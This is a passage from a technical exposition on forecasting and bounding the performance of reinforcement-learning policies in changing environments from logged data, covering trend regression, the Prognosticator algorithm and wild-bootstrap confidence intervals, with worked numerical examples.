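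OPFV's estimate can be wrong if an unannounced change occurs anywhere in the matched data. If performance on Sundays was 0.60 for eight weeks and 0.40 for the last two, OPFV estimates 0.56 for next Sunday when its model misses the drop. A model that learns the drop and carries the new level forward would correct the estimate to 0.40. Neither model can account for a change after the last observation.

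*Non-Stationary Off-Policy Optimization* (2020) deals with unannounced changes in contextual bandits by assuming a hidden state that stays fixed for a while and then switches. According to Shimizu and colleagues, its algorithm groups the logged data by detecting the switches or by fitting a model of the hidden state. The algorithm must then keep updating while the policy runs, and it can't handle conditions that never appeared in the log.

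OPFV can also fail when the log doesn't cover the target season. If the shop opened in February and wants to evaluate a policy for its first December, the log contains no December observations. With the month as the time feature, $p(\phi(t'))$ is zero and OPFV is undefined. Using "winter" as the feature instead lets OPFV use the February data, but holiday shopping makes February a poor substitute for December, so the estimate is unreliable.

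Before December, Liu and colleagues' method can give only the old model's prediction, without a correction or an interval. Once December begins, the method can treat the month like any other new period, even though the shop has never had a December before. But the shop would first have to collect some December sales under its existing policy, and much of the season could be over before it had enough for a reliable interval.

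## Forecasting the performance of a policy that was not run

Matching next Sunday with past Sundays works only if the future resembles some part of the log. When a drug is gradually losing its effect, next month will be worse than any month on record, so no past month matches it. An analyst may still be able to extrapolate the decline in the log. To do this for an untried policy, the analyst must make an assumption about how performance changes from one episode to the next.

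### Why the log is not enough

The earlier example of a drug that either keeps working or meets sudden resistance showed that a lower bound valid for every possible future is useless. Point estimates have the same problem. Suppose returns lie between 0 and 1, and after identical pasts the policy's performance is 0 in one process and 1 in another. Any estimate computed from the log then has an expected error of at least 0.5 in one of them. An analyst who ignores the log and always answers 0.5 is never off by more than that. Neither more data nor perfect knowledge of the rules in every past episode would lower the worst-case error.

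### A limit on how fast the rules change

A natural assumption is that the rules change only slightly between episodes. Chandak and colleagues prove what this implies for performance. For every state and action, let the transition probabilities change by at most $\varepsilon_P$ from one episode to the next, adding up the absolute changes over all next states. Let the expected reward change by at most $\varepsilon_R$, and let every reward lie between $-R_{\max}$ and $R_{\max}$. Then, for any policy $\pi$,

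$$|\rho_k(\pi)-\rho_{k+\delta}(\pi)|\le L\delta,\qquad L=\frac{\gamma R_{\max}}{(1-\gamma)^2}\,\varepsilon_P+\frac{\varepsilon_R}{1-\gamma}.$$

In the proof, performance is a sum over states of the discounted time the policy spends in each state multiplied by the reward it earns there. Both factors can change between consecutive episodes. The rewards change by at most $\varepsilon_R$ at each step, and the discount factors sum to $1/(1-\gamma)$, which gives the second term.

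The first term covers the time spent in each state. At each step, a small amount of probability can shift to different next states. A run that goes to a different state may follow a different path until it ends, so one shift can affect about $1/(1-\gamma)$ later steps. A shift can also occur at about $1/(1-\gamma)$ steps, so the factor is squared. Adding up the changes over $\delta$ episodes gives $L\delta$.

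With $\gamma=0.99$, $R_{\max}=1$, $\varepsilon_P=0.001$ and $\varepsilon_R=0$, the constant is $L=0.99\times0.001/0.01^2=9.9$, and returns lie between −100 and 100. If a policy's current performance is 100, the highest possible, the theorem guarantees a performance of at least −98 after 20 episodes. After 21 episodes, the lower bound is below −100, so it gives no information. If the policy's current performance is 0, this happens after 11 episodes.

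A simple example shows that the loss can come close to the theorem's bound. A machine earns 1 per step while it works and loses 1 per step once it breaks, and it can't be repaired. At first it never breaks, so its performance is 100. In the next episode it breaks with probability 0.0005 at each step. The probability that it keeps working falls by the same amount, so the total change is 0.001. Performance drops to 90.6, a loss of 9.4, compared with a bound of 9.9.

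The bound is looser over many episodes. If the breakdown probability keeps rising by 0.0005 per episode, it reaches 1% after 20 episodes and performance is about 0.5, still far above −98. Chandak and colleagues use an example to show that the bound is tight, but they set $\gamma=0$, which removes the first term, so the example tests only the effect of the rewards.

The squared factor overstates the effect of $\gamma$, because the range of possible returns also grows with $\gamma$. As a share of that range, the first term is $\gamma\varepsilon_P/\big(2(1-\gamma)\big)$ per episode, or about 5% in the example. With $\gamma=0.9$ it is 0.45%, so the bound takes about 220 episodes to cross the whole range. A drift limit can therefore be useful for short tasks that change very slowly. For longer tasks, Chandak and colleagues conclude that the limits would have to be so small that the problem is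 effectively stationary.

### Assuming a smooth trend

The drift bound is weak because it allows every small change in the rules to hurt the policy in the same direction. In practice many changes have little effect on performance, or partly cancel. Chandak and colleagues therefore drop the limits on the rules and make an assumption about performance directly:

$$\rho_i(\pi)=\phi(i)\,\theta+\xi_i\qquad\text{for } i=1,\dots,k+\delta .$$

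Here $\phi(i)$ is a list of $d$ known functions of the episode number, called a basis, and $\theta$ is a list of unknown coefficients. The trend $\phi(i)\theta$ is a straight line if the basis is $(1,i)$, for example, and a horizontal line, which is the stationary case, if the basis is the single function 1. The noise $\xi_i$ has mean zero and is independent across episodes. It represents chance differences between the rules of different episodes, such as some days being busier than others. Noise in a future episode can't be predicted from the log, so the forecast estimates the trend value $\phi(k+\delta)\theta$.

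The impossibility argument doesn't apply here because the assumption covers the future episode as well as the past ones. It also restricts the future much more than a drift limit does. For example, the treatment whose performance starts at 0.89 and falls by 0.01 a day is at 0.60 on day 30. An analyst who assumes a straight-line trend would forecast 0.30 for day 60, while one who knows only that performance can't change by more than 0.01 a day could only place it between 0.30 and 0.90.

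In exchange, the assumption rules out several kinds of change:

- Performance can't jump. Chandak and colleagues mention a robot that suffers damage, gets better sensors or starts a completely new task.
- The noise can't persist. A flu wave that makes a treatment look worse for two weeks violates the assumption, because the errors on neighbouring days then have the same sign.
- The agent's own actions can't cause the change.
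- The same few functions must describe the whole history, however long it gets. A straight line fails this test eventually, since the treatment's trend would reach −0.10 on day 100 although its returns can't be negative.

Evaluating one policy requires the assumption to hold only for that policy, but searching for a better one requires it to hold for every policy considered, each with its own coefficients and noise. Chandak and colleagues suggest testing statistically how well the curve fits before relying on it, though such a test can check only the fit to past episodes. They acknowledge that real trends will match any chosen form only approximately, and that performance in their own diabetes simulator can violate the assumption.

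### Reactive and predictive estimates

The idea of forecasting an untried policy's performance came before this assumption. Thomas, Theocharous and colleagues (2017), in *Predictive Off-Policy Policy Evaluation for Nonstationary Decision Problems*, propose a procedure that works with any forecasting method:

1. Use importance sampling to estimate how the evaluation policy would have performed in each past episode.
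2. Arrange the estimates in order of time.
3. Fit a standard time-series model to them and use its prediction for the next episode.

The first step works even when the rules change between episodes, because each weighted return estimates the policy's performance under the rules of its own episode. After that step, the states and actions are no longer needed. The forecast uses one noisy number per episode, as if someone had run the policy all along and recorded its returns.

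Thomas and colleagues call the usual average of these estimates "reactive" because it adjusts to a change only after it has happened. A predictive estimate is meant to anticipate the change. With a steady trend, the average estimates performance at the middle of the log, so it lags the next episode by half the log's length plus half an episode. A longer log therefore makes the average less accurate. For the treatment, its error for the next day grows from 0.155 after 30 days of data to 0.305 after 60.

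In their model, the agent's actions can also change the rules, as when hard braking wears down a car's brake pads. Forecasting then requires a further correction, which Chandak and colleagues developed in separate work.

### Tests on websites and a worn-out car

To find out whether change matters in practice, Thomas and colleagues collected three years of data from an Adobe marketing customer's website. Each visit is an episode, the action is the choice of promotion to display, and performance is the average number of orders per visit. They evaluated the policy that had actually run, so every importance weight was 1 and the weights couldn't have created a false trend. Orders per visit rose markedly over the three years. The difference between the first 500 days and the next 500 was significant in a t-test ($p<0.005$). The test assumes that days are independent, so a long sales campaign could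 make the difference look more certain than it is.

The forecasts came from ARIMA, a standard class of models that predicts the next value of a series from its recent values, recent changes and recent forecast errors. These forecasts were compared with the average of all past estimates on data from the websites of three large companies. The data mixed logs from the evaluation policy with logs from other policies.

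The researchers also simulated wear in the hill-climbing car. Over 20,000 episodes, the engine gradually lost about 31% of its power, and the estimated performance fell from about −400 to about −650. They combined every 100 episodes into one point before forecasting.

| Data | Amount of change | Error of the past average | Error of the forecast |
|---|---|---|---|
| Simulated car | Strong | 68.152 | 17.201 |
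| Website 1 | Strong | 0.006811 | 0.00334 |
| Website 2 | Mild | 0.00029 | 0.000248 |
| Website 3 | Little | 0.012 | 0.012 |

Forecasting cut the root-mean-square error by about three quarters for the car, by half on the first website and by 14% on the second. It made no visible difference on the third, though the paper's text reports lower errors on all three websites. Forecasting did not increase the error when there was little change to predict.

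Nobody knows the true performance on the websites, so the researchers compared each prediction with the next importance sampling estimate, which is noisy. If the noise is independent of the predictions, it adds the same amount to both methods' squared errors, so the forecast's relative advantage is larger than the table shows.

Two other features of the tests weaken the evidence. They compare the procedure only with the average over the entire past, which is a poor method when performance is changing. A moving average of recent estimates would also have reduced the lag, so the comparison doesn't separate the benefit of extending a trend from the benefit of giving less weight to old data. The tests also cover only predictions of the next point in the series, not the harder problem of predicting performance several months ahead. Thomas and colleagues offer no theoretical guarantee for the procedure.

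### A forecast from four episodes

*Optimizing for the Future in Non-Stationary MDPs* replaces the general time-series model with least-squares regression on a fixed basis. This makes the forecast a simple formula. Let $\hat\rho_i(\pi)$ be the importance sampling estimate for episode $i$, let $Y$ be the column of these estimates, and let $\Phi$ be the matrix whose $i$-th row is $\phi(i)$. The forecast is

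$$\hat\rho_{k+\delta}(\pi)=\phi(k+\delta)\,(\Phi^\top\Phi)^{-1}\Phi^\top Y=\sum_{i=1}^{k}c_i\,\hat\rho_i(\pi).$$

The coefficients $c_i$ depend on the basis and the episode numbers but not on the estimates.

Suppose the estimates for four episodes are 1.1, 0.8, 0.9 and 0.6. The first estimate can exceed 1 even if no return does, because its importance weight can be greater than 1. The average is 0.85. The least-squares line falls by 0.14 per episode and passes through 0.85 at the midpoint, 2.5, so its value at episode 5 is $0.85-2.5\times0.14=0.50$.

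The coefficients on the four episodes, from oldest to most recent, are −0.5, 0, 0.5 and 1, and they give the same forecast: $-0.55+0+0.45+0.6=0.50$. Because the first coefficient is negative, an estimate for episode 1 that was 0.1 higher would have lowered the forecast by 0.05, since the fitted line would have fallen more steeply.

If the trend assumption holds, the forecast is unbiased, because each estimate equals $\phi(i)\theta$ on average and least squares recovers $\theta$ exactly from values that lie on the curve. *Optimizing for the Future* proves unbiasedness and consistency only for the stationary case, so its proofs don't cover the changing environments the method is designed for.

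Removing the bias makes the estimate noisier. If the four estimates have independent errors with the same variance $\sigma^2$, their average has variance $0.25\sigma^2$. The forecast has variance $(0.25+0+0.25+1)\sigma^2=1.5\sigma^2$, six times as much. In a long log the difference is smaller. The variance of a straight-line forecast for the next episode is

$$\frac{4k+2}{k(k-1)}\,\sigma^2\approx\frac{4\sigma^2}{k},$$

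compared with $\sigma^2/k$ for the average, so the standard error is about twice as large.

For a straight-line trend and a long log, forecasting therefore has a lower mean squared error than averaging only if performance changes by more than about $\sigma\sqrt{12/k}$ over the log. In the two-action example from the start, weighted rewards had a standard deviation of $\sigma = 2.2$, so the threshold for $k = 1{,}000$ episodes is 0.24, compared with a performance of 1.6. If performance changes by less than 0.24, the average is more accurate even though it is biased.

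### Searching for a policy with a good future

Since the forecast is a weighted sum, it is easy to improve by adjusting the policy. With $\nabla$ for the derivative with respect to the policy's parameters,

$$\nabla\hat\rho_{k+\delta}(\pi)=\sum_{i=1}^{k}c_i\,\nabla\hat\rho_i(\pi).$$

A program can compute how a small change in the policy would affect each past estimate, combine these effects using the coefficients $c_i$, and move the policy's parameters in the direction that raises the forecast. *Optimizing for the Future* calls this algorithm Prognosticator. The search requires no model of how the rules change and no new data. If the new policy will run for several episodes before the next update, the search can maximize the average forecast over those episodes.

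Suppose two policies would have had these performances in the last four episodes:

| Policy | Episode 1 | Episode 2 | Episode 3 | Episode 4 | Average | Forecast for episode 5 |
|---|---|---|---|---|---|---|
| A | 0.9 | 0.8 | 0.7 | 0.6 | 0.75 | 0.5 |
| B | 0.3 | 0.4 | 0.5 | 0.6 | 0.45 | 0.7 |

Maximising average past performance selects A, while using only the latest episode can't distinguish A from B. Maximising the forecast selects B, partly because B did badly in episode 1. The paper notes that the negative coefficients have an unusual consequence, which is that *minimising* performance on some old data can help find a policy that does well in the future.

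The negative coefficients also let the search raise a policy's forecast by lowering one of its past estimates. Suppose the policy with estimates 1.1, 0.8, 0.9 and 0.6 is changed to give zero probability to an action logged in episode 1, and the other three estimates stay the same. The first estimate becomes 0 and the forecast rises from 0.50 to 1.05, above the highest possible return. The log contains no evidence that the new policy would do well. Its forecast rises only because it avoids an action that the old policy took once. A term in the algorithm's objective that rewards randomness discourages such extreme policies and makes the policy try a variety of actions, which supplies useful data for later estimates.

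The paper tests Prognosticator on three simulated problems: recommending items to a user whose interests change over time, steering an agent towards a moving goal, and setting insulin doses for a patient whose response to insulin varies. Prognosticator was more robust to change than two methods that adapt as data arrive, one using only recent episodes and the other maximising average performance over the whole past. These results support forecasting when a simulated environment changes gradually. However, recommending items to a user with seasonal interests is a favourable case, because a basis of sine and cosine functions can describe seasonal cycles well.

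The algorithm picks a policy based on its forecast performance without testing whether the forecast is reliable. Several of its designers later worked on Chandak and colleagues' safe method, which puts a confidence interval around the forecast. They warn that it would be "irresponsible" to apply the earlier algorithm to safety-critical problems.

### Weighted least squares

Importance weights vary by chance, and ordinary least squares can mistake this variation for a trend. The four estimates above could have come from the following log:

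| Episode | Return in the log | Importance weight | Estimate |
|---|---|---|---|
| 1 | 0.55 | 2 | 1.1 |
| 2 | 0.80 | 1 | 0.8 |
| 3 | 0.60 | 1.5 | 0.9 |
| 4 | 0.80 | 0.75 | 0.6 |

The returns rise from 0.55 to 0.80, while the estimates fall because the later episodes happened to have smaller weights.

*Optimizing for the Future* also has a version that fits the curve to the returns and uses the importance weights $w_i$ to decide how much each episode counts:

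$$\hat\theta=\arg\min_\theta\sum_{i=1}^{k}w_i\big(G_i-\phi(i)\theta\big)^2 .$$

Multiplying a squared error by $w_i$ makes its expected value equal to the expected squared error for an episode run under $\pi$. The fitted curve therefore describes how $\pi$ performs, although the returns come from the behaviour policy. If the only basis function is a constant, the method is weighted importance sampling.

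In the example, the weighted line rises by about 0.06 per episode and gives a forecast of 0.80 for episode 5, compared with 0.50 from the ordinary version. These four episodes don't show which forecast is closer to the truth, and the large gap between the forecasts mainly reflects how little information the episodes contain about the trend.

The weighted version usually has lower variance. When the basis is a constant, the fitted value is a weighted average of the logged returns, so it stays within their range however large the weights get. A sloping line can leave that range, especially when it extends beyond the logged episodes. The weighted version is, however, biased in small samples. If one episode has a much larger weight than all the others, the curve passes close to that episode's return, and the other returns have little effect. Importance sampling produces a few large weights when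 episodes are long, so neither version solves the problem of long horizons.

### Extrapolation and the choice of basis

A forecast lies outside the range of the data, so small errors in the fitted curve grow. If the analyst looks as far ahead as the log reaches back, the variance of a straight-line forecast is about $28\sigma^2/k$, seven times as large as for the next episode. This holds even when the trend really is a straight line. More flexible curves are much less stable, as the four estimates show:

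| Basis | Coefficients on episodes 1 to 4 | Forecast for episode 5 | Variance |
|---|---|---|---|
| Constant | 0.25, 0.25, 0.25, 0.25 | 0.85 | $0.25\sigma^2$ |
| Straight line | −0.5, 0, 0.5, 1 | 0.50 | $1.5\sigma^2$ |
| Quadratic | 0.75, −1.25, −0.75, 2.25 | 0.50 | $7.75\sigma^2$ |
| Cubic | −1, 4, −6, 4 | −0.90 | $69\sigma^2$ |

The cubic curve passes through all four estimates but forecasts −0.90, which is impossible if returns are non-negative. The quadratic gives the same forecast as the straight line here only because these four estimates show no curvature. Changing the last estimate by 0.1 would change the linear forecast by 0.1, the quadratic by 0.225 and the cubic by 0.4.

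A basis that is too simple causes bias instead. Suppose the treatment's performance falls to 0.60 by day 30 and then stops falling. The straight line forecasts 0.30 for day 60, half the true value. The average of the first thirty days, 0.745, is closer, so a forecast can do worse than the reactive estimate it replaces. The first thirty days of data contain no sign that the decline will stop, because it is steady throughout that period.

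Chandak and colleagues favour a Fourier basis, which consists of a constant and the functions $\sin(2\pi nx)$ and $\cos(2\pi nx)$ for $n=1,\dots,d$. It can represent many shapes, and its values stay bounded however far ahead one forecasts, unlike those of a polynomial. The variable $x$ must be a rescaled time. If it were the episode number, every sine would be 0 and every cosine 1, so the basis could describe only a constant.

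The scale matters because every curve built from these functions repeats whenever $x$ increases by 1. If the analyst sets $x$ to the day number divided by 30 in a thirty-day log, the forecast for day 31 equals the fitted value for day 1. For a steadily declining treatment, that would predict a sudden recovery. If performance follows a cycle of known length, the scale should match that cycle. Otherwise the period should be much longer than the log and the forecast together. The sines and cosines then cover only part of a cycle and behave much like polynomials, including their instability outside the data.

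Both choices fit one shape to the whole log. The ARIMA models of Thomas and colleagues adapt more to the recent past. Chandak and colleagues suggest such models for trends without a lasting global shape and for noise that persists between episodes. With ordinary regression, persistent noise distorts the forecast most when it falls near the end of the log. In the four-episode example, a temporary dip that lowers the last two estimates by 0.1 each lowers the linear forecast by 0.15, because the regression fits the dip as part of the decline.

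Shimizu and colleagues agree that Prognosticator often does better than methods that ignore change, but they argue that the time index alone is a poor basis for predicting the future, as the treatment that stops declining illustrates. They also object that frequent changes force the analyst to split the data into many short periods, each with a noisy estimate.

The second criticism is only partly right, because a regression with a fixed basis pools the data from all the periods. Suppose a log has 1,000 observations whose weighted rewards have variance $\sigma^2$. A straight-line forecast for the next period has a variance of $0.006\sigma^2$ if the log is split into 4 periods of 250, and about $0.004\sigma^2$ if it is split into 100 periods of 10. Frequent changes raise the variance if they make the trend complicated enough to need more basis functions.

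An analyst can compare bases by fitting each one to the first part of the log, predicting the later estimates, and measuring the errors. Thomas and colleagues compared their two methods this way. To choose a basis for forecasts three months ahead, the analyst should test predictions three months ahead, since a flexible curve may do well one day ahead and fail badly over a longer period. A one-year log contains only four separate three-month periods, and the first has no earlier data to forecast it from. That leaves at most three independent tests, too few to choose reliably between bases that fit the past about equally well.

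## Confidence intervals for a forecast

The straight line fitted to the four estimates gave a forecast of 0.50, but the estimates lay up to 0.12 from the line. Different random outcomes in the logged episodes would have given a different line, so a user needs to know how much the forecast could vary. The bounds for stationary logs don't measure this, because they apply to an average over past episodes and the forecast is for future ones.

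### One history with uneven errors

Ideally, we would measure the forecast's uncertainty by repeating the whole history with new random outcomes and comparing the resulting forecasts. But a log contains only one sequence of MDPs, and each episode gives one estimate of how the evaluation policy $\pi$ would have performed. We can therefore estimate the noise only from the differences between these estimates and the fitted trend.

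Those distances are awkward to work with. Operators change the behaviour policy from time to time, and the estimates vary much less when that policy resembles $\pi$. The errors are also skewed, because most importance weights are small and a few are very large.

The textbook interval uses Student's t-distribution and assumes that the errors are normal and have equal variance. Suppose a long log of $k$ episodes has errors with a standard deviation of 0.5 in its first half and 2 in its second half, after a change of behaviour policy. A straight-line forecast for the next episode gives the most weight to the recent, noisier episodes, so its variance is $14.1/k$, but the textbook formula pools all the errors and gives $8.5/k$. The nominal 95% interval contains the true value in only about 87% of logs, however large $k$ is.

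Several bootstrap methods fail too, Chandak and colleagues explain:

- The pairs bootstrap draws pairs of episode number and estimate with replacement. But episode numbers aren't random, and each occurs exactly once. With four episodes, 32% of the resamples omit episode 4, and one in 64 repeats a single episode four times, which doesn't determine a line.
- The residual bootstrap keeps the fitted trend and shuffles the errors among the episodes. In the example above, this would move large errors from the second half into the first and lead to the same mistake as the textbook formula. MacKinnon (2012), in *Inference Based on the Wild Bootstrap*, points out how strong its assumption of identically distributed errors is.
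- The block bootstrap draws stretches of consecutive episodes, which preserves the correlation between neighbours. It requires a stationary process, since an early stretch pasted at the end of the log would destroy the trend.

### Flipping the signs of the errors

Chandak and colleagues use the wild bootstrap, a method from econometrics. It keeps each error in its own episode and changes only its sign, which preserves the differences in noise between episodes.

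The method needs a standard error for the forecast. Since the forecast is a weighted sum $\sum_i c_i\hat\rho_i(\pi)$ of the estimates, independent errors give it a variance equal to the sum of $c_i^2$ times the variance of each estimate. Those variances are unknown, so the squared regression errors take their place:

$$\hat s^2=\sum_{i=1}^{k}c_i^2\,\hat\xi_i^2 .$$

Here $\hat\xi_i$ is the fitted value for episode $i$ minus the estimate. The procedure is as follows:

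1. Fit the trend to the estimates, and record the fitted values $\hat Y_i$, the errors $\hat\xi_i$, the forecast $\hat\rho$ and its standard error $\hat s$.
2. Draw a sign $\sigma_i$ for each episode, $+1$ or $-1$ with equal probability, and form the pseudo-data $Y_i^*=\hat Y_i+\sigma_i\hat\xi_i$.
3. Fit the trend again, to the pseudo-data, and compute a new forecast $\hat\rho^*$ and its standard error $\hat s^*$ from the new errors.
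4. Compute the pseudo t-statistic $t^*=(\hat\rho^*-\hat\rho)/\hat s^*$.
5. Repeat steps 2 to 4 many times and sort the values of $t^*$.

With $t^*_q$ for the value below which a share $q$ of the pseudo t-statistics lie, the interval is

$$\big[\hat\rho-\hat s\,t^*_{1-\alpha/2},\;\;\hat\rho-\hat s\,t^*_{\alpha/2}\big].$$

The upper percentile sets the lower end of the interval. If the pseudo-forecasts often exceed the original forecast by two standard errors, the original may exceed the true value by as much, so the interval has to extend that far below the original forecast.

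The analyst uses the difference between $\hat\rho^*$ and $\hat\rho$ to approximate the unknown difference between $\hat\rho$ and the true value. The fitted line is the true trend in the pseudo-data, so the analyst can measure how far a forecast misses. Dividing by $\hat s^*$ also accounts for variation in the estimated standard error from sample to sample.

Random signs give each pseudo-error a mean of zero and preserve its square and fourth power, but not its cube, which measures skew. Reversing all the signs turns $t^*$ into $-t^*$, so the interval is symmetric around the forecast, apart from the randomness of the draws. The method therefore handles the unequal variances well but doesn't account for the skew from importance weights.

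### The four episodes again

The table shows one draw, in which the second and fourth errors change sign.

| Episode | Estimate | Fitted value | Error | Sign | Pseudo-data |
|---|---|---|---|---|---|
| 1 | 1.1 | 1.06 | −0.04 | + | 1.02 |
| 2 | 0.8 | 0.92 | 0.12 | − | 0.80 |
| 3 | 0.9 | 0.78 | −0.12 | + | 0.66 |
| 4 | 0.6 | 0.64 | 0.04 | − | 0.60 |

The coefficients for episode 5 were −0.5, 0, 0.5 and 1, so the original standard error is

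$$\hat s=\sqrt{0.25\times0.04^2+0.25\times0.12^2+0.04^2}\approx0.075 .$$

The line through the pseudo-data also falls by 0.14 per episode, but it lies lower and gives a forecast of 0.42. Its errors all have size 0.04, which makes $\hat s^*$ about 0.049. The pseudo t-statistic is $(0.42-0.50)/0.049\approx-1.63$.

Four episodes have only 16 sign patterns, and their pseudo t-statistics range from −2.00 to 2.00. Each pattern makes up 6.25% of the total, so the 2.5% and 97.5% points are the two extremes, and the interval is $0.50\pm0.15$.

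That interval is far too narrow. The textbook interval for the same data is $0.50\pm0.67$. A line fitted to four points passes close to the first and last of them, so the residuals understate the noise. If the errors all have variance $\sigma^2$, the forecast has variance $1.5\sigma^2$, but $\hat s^2$ averages only $0.55\sigma^2$. The pseudo t-statistics correct part of this underestimate, since refitting shrinks $\hat s^*$ in the same way, but not all of it with so few patterns. This example, with four points and a straight line, is only meant to illustrate the steps.

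With more episodes, the number of patterns grows as $2^k$, so a program draws a random selection of them. Chandak and colleagues draw 500 for their final safety test. While searching for a policy, they draw 200 and use a version that needs less computation because it reads the interval from the sorted pseudo-forecasts without computing $\hat s^*$. In the example, that version gives an interval of 0.38 to 0.62. They consider it less accurate but good enough for a search.

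### What Theorem 2 guarantees

Theorem 2 in the paper by Chandak and colleagues states that the probability that the interval contains $\rho_{k+\delta}(\pi)$ approaches $1-\alpha$ under these conditions:

- The performance of $\pi$ follows $\phi(i)\theta$ plus independent noise with mean zero, in the future episode as well as the past ones.
- The basis $\phi$ is a Fourier basis with a fixed number of terms.
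- Every behaviour policy gives every action a probability above some constant $c>0$ in every state.
- The logged trajectories are independent.
- The number of episodes $k$ tends to infinity.

The proof starts by rearranging the interval, which contains the true value exactly when $t=(\hat\rho-\rho)/\hat s$ lies between $t^*_{\alpha/2}$ and $t^*_{1-\alpha/2}$. So it is enough to show that $t$ and $t^*$ have the same limiting distribution.

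Djogbenou, MacKinnon and Nielsen (2019) prove that result in *Asymptotic Theory and Wild Bootstrap Inference with Clustered Errors*. In a linear regression with independent errors, the largest gap between the two distribution functions tends to zero. The theorem covers any fixed linear combination of the regression coefficients, including a forecast.

Chandak and colleagues then check the conditions. The errors combine noise in the trend with noise from importance sampling, both of which have mean zero and are independent across episodes. The errors are also bounded, because returns are bounded and a minimum action probability of $c$ keeps each ratio below $1/c$ in episodes of limited length. The theorem they cite requires the forecast to be a combination of length one. The Fourier basis meets this requirement because its functions, divided by $\sqrt{d+1}$, have squares that always sum to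 1. Substituting $t^*$ for $t$ gives a limiting probability of $(1-\alpha/2)-\alpha/2=1-\alpha$.

Djogbenou and colleagues also show, under the same assumptions, that $t$ itself approaches a normal distribution, so the interval $\hat\rho\pm1.96\,\hat s$ has the same guarantee in the limit as the bootstrap, without resampling. The bootstrap is preferable for its accuracy in moderate samples. Chandak and colleagues cite results that its coverage error typically shrinks at a rate between $n^{-1/2}$ and $n^{-3/2}$, compared with $n^{-1/2}$ for a standard t-interval. Neither rate gives the error for a particular log.

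Whether the limit applies depends on how the basis measures time. The proof requires the basis functions to be linearly independent, which rules out using the episode number as $x$. Djogbenou and colleagues also require $\Phi^\top\Phi/k$ to converge to an invertible matrix as the log grows. Both conditions hold if $x=i/K$, where $K$ is a fixed cycle length that is long enough for the number of terms. But performance must then repeat every $K$ episodes, and letting $k$ grow means observing more cycles. If the cycle is a year and the log covers ninety days, the analyst has observed only about a quarter of one cycle, which is far from the many cycles the limit requires.

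The independence condition is also easy to violate. If an operator uses earlier results to choose each behaviour policy, later trajectories depend on earlier ones.

The theorem applies to a single policy chosen without looking at the data. *Statistical Inference in Reinforcement Learning* (2025), a survey, notes that nearly all off-policy intervals take the policy as known in advance. It sorts them into four groups, according to whether they use a model, a value function, importance sampling or a combination of the last two. The theorem's interval also covers only the trend value, so actual performance in the future episode can fall outside the interval even when the trend value is inside it.

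### Few episodes, a jump and persistent noise

In the two-action example from the start, a short log can produce a confidence interval that misses the true performance. Action B appeared with probability 0.2 and gave a weighted reward of 6, while A gave 0.5, and the true performance was a constant 1.6. 11% of ten-episode logs contain no B. Every estimate is then 0.5 and every error is zero, so the interval shrinks to the single point 0.5.

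Another 27% of such logs contain exactly one B, and the forecast then depends heavily on when it occurred. A straight-line fit gives a forecast of −0.6 for episode 11 if the B came first and 2.7 if it came last. In the first case the standard error is 0.84, so the interval must extend 2.6 standard errors upward to reach the true value. A large weight missing from the early episodes raises the line's slope and can push the forecast's lower bound too high, whereas an unseen large weight could only make the stationary lower bounds more conservative.

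A jump in performance breaks the trend assumption. Suppose a robot gets better sensors halfway through the log, and its performance rises from 0.4 to 0.8 and stays there. A straight line forecasts about 0.9 for the next episode. If the estimates have a standard deviation of 0.8, the 95% interval from 1,000 episodes is about $0.9\pm0.1$ and contains the true value of 0.8 in about half of all logs. With 4,000 episodes, the interval is half as wide and contains 0.8 in less than 3% of logs. The sign flips measure how much the fitted line varies, but they can't show that a line is the wrong shape.

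Noise that persists for several episodes makes the interval too narrow even when the trend is right. Flipping each sign separately treats seven bad days in a row as seven independent pieces of evidence. If the errors of any two days in the same week have a correlation of 0.5, the variance of a forecast from a long log of daily episodes is about $1+6\times0.5=4$ times what the formula for $\hat s^2$ gives. A nominal 95% interval then has half the correct width and contains the true value about 67% of the time.

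Djogbenou and colleagues study a method for errors that are correlated within groups but independent between them. The standard error sums each group's contributions before squaring, and the wild cluster bootstrap randomly flips the signs of all errors in a group together. If the groups are weeks, a year of daily data counts as about 52 observations. The method can still fail when there are few groups or their sizes differ a lot. It also doesn't cover a flu wave that continues from one week into the next, because errors in different weeks are then correlated. For such errors, Chandak and colleagues point to versions of the wild bootstrap made for autoregressive models, which they leave to future work.

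### Forecasting the whole distribution of returns

Outcomes can change in important ways without changing the mean. Suppose a treatment at first gives every patient a return of 0.5, and later gives half of the patients 0 and the other half 1. The mean return is still 0.5, so a forecast of it is flat, even though the worst outcomes have become much worse.

Chandak, Niekum and colleagues (2021), in *Universal Off-Policy Evaluation*, therefore estimate the probability that the return under $\pi$ is at most $\nu$, for every value $\nu$:

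$$\hat F(\nu)=\frac1n\sum_{i=1}^n w_i\,\mathbb 1\{G_i\le\nu\}.$$

The importance-weighted share of logged episodes with a return of $\nu$ or less estimates the probability that the new policy's return is at most $\nu$. As $\nu$ varies, this probability traces a curve that determines the mean, the variance, the median and the average of the worst 10% of returns. To bound the curve, one can compute intervals at a few key points and extend them to the rest, because the curve never falls as $\nu$ rises. With probability at least $1-\alpha$, the true curve lies inside the resulting band everywhere. The most pessimistic curve in the band then gives a lower bound on the mean or on the average of the worst 10% of returns, and all these bounds hold simultaneously.

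If the rules change smoothly, the method treats each key point as its own time series. Each episode contributes the value $w_i\mathbb 1\{G_i\le\nu\}$, least squares extends the trend to the future episode, and the wild bootstrap supplies an interval. These intervals are approximate. The paper gives their coverage error as order $L^{-1/2}$ for $L$ past episodes, the slowest rate in the range quoted above for bootstraps. The permitted failure probability also has to be divided among the key points. A total of 5% split across seven points leaves about 0.7% for each, so the intervals depend on extreme percentiles.

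The underlying assumption is stronger than the one for the mean. At every $\nu$, the probability of a return of at most $\nu$ must follow the chosen basis over time. Suppose the fading treatment gives every patient on day $i$ a return of exactly $0.90-0.01i$. The mean return follows a straight line, but the probability of a return of at most 0.70 jumps from 0 on day 19 to 1 on day 20, so a basis that fits the mean exactly would fit this probability badly.

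The method was tested on a simulated recommender system with five items whose rewards changed at different speeds. A random policy generated 1,000 episodes, and the policy under evaluation was nearly optimal for episode 1,001. When rewards stayed fixed, the stationary band and the wild-bootstrap band both roughly contained the true curve, and the stationary band was tighter. When rewards changed, the stationary band missed the curve, by a wide margin at high speeds. The wild-bootstrap band was more accurate at every speed and widened as the fluctuations grew. Each setting had only 30 trials, too few to tell whether the coverage was 95% or, say, 85%.

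### Intervals that hold for any number of episodes

The wild bootstrap interval has no guarantee at any particular $k$. An analyst who knows a limit on the change can construct a finite-sample interval for a future episode.

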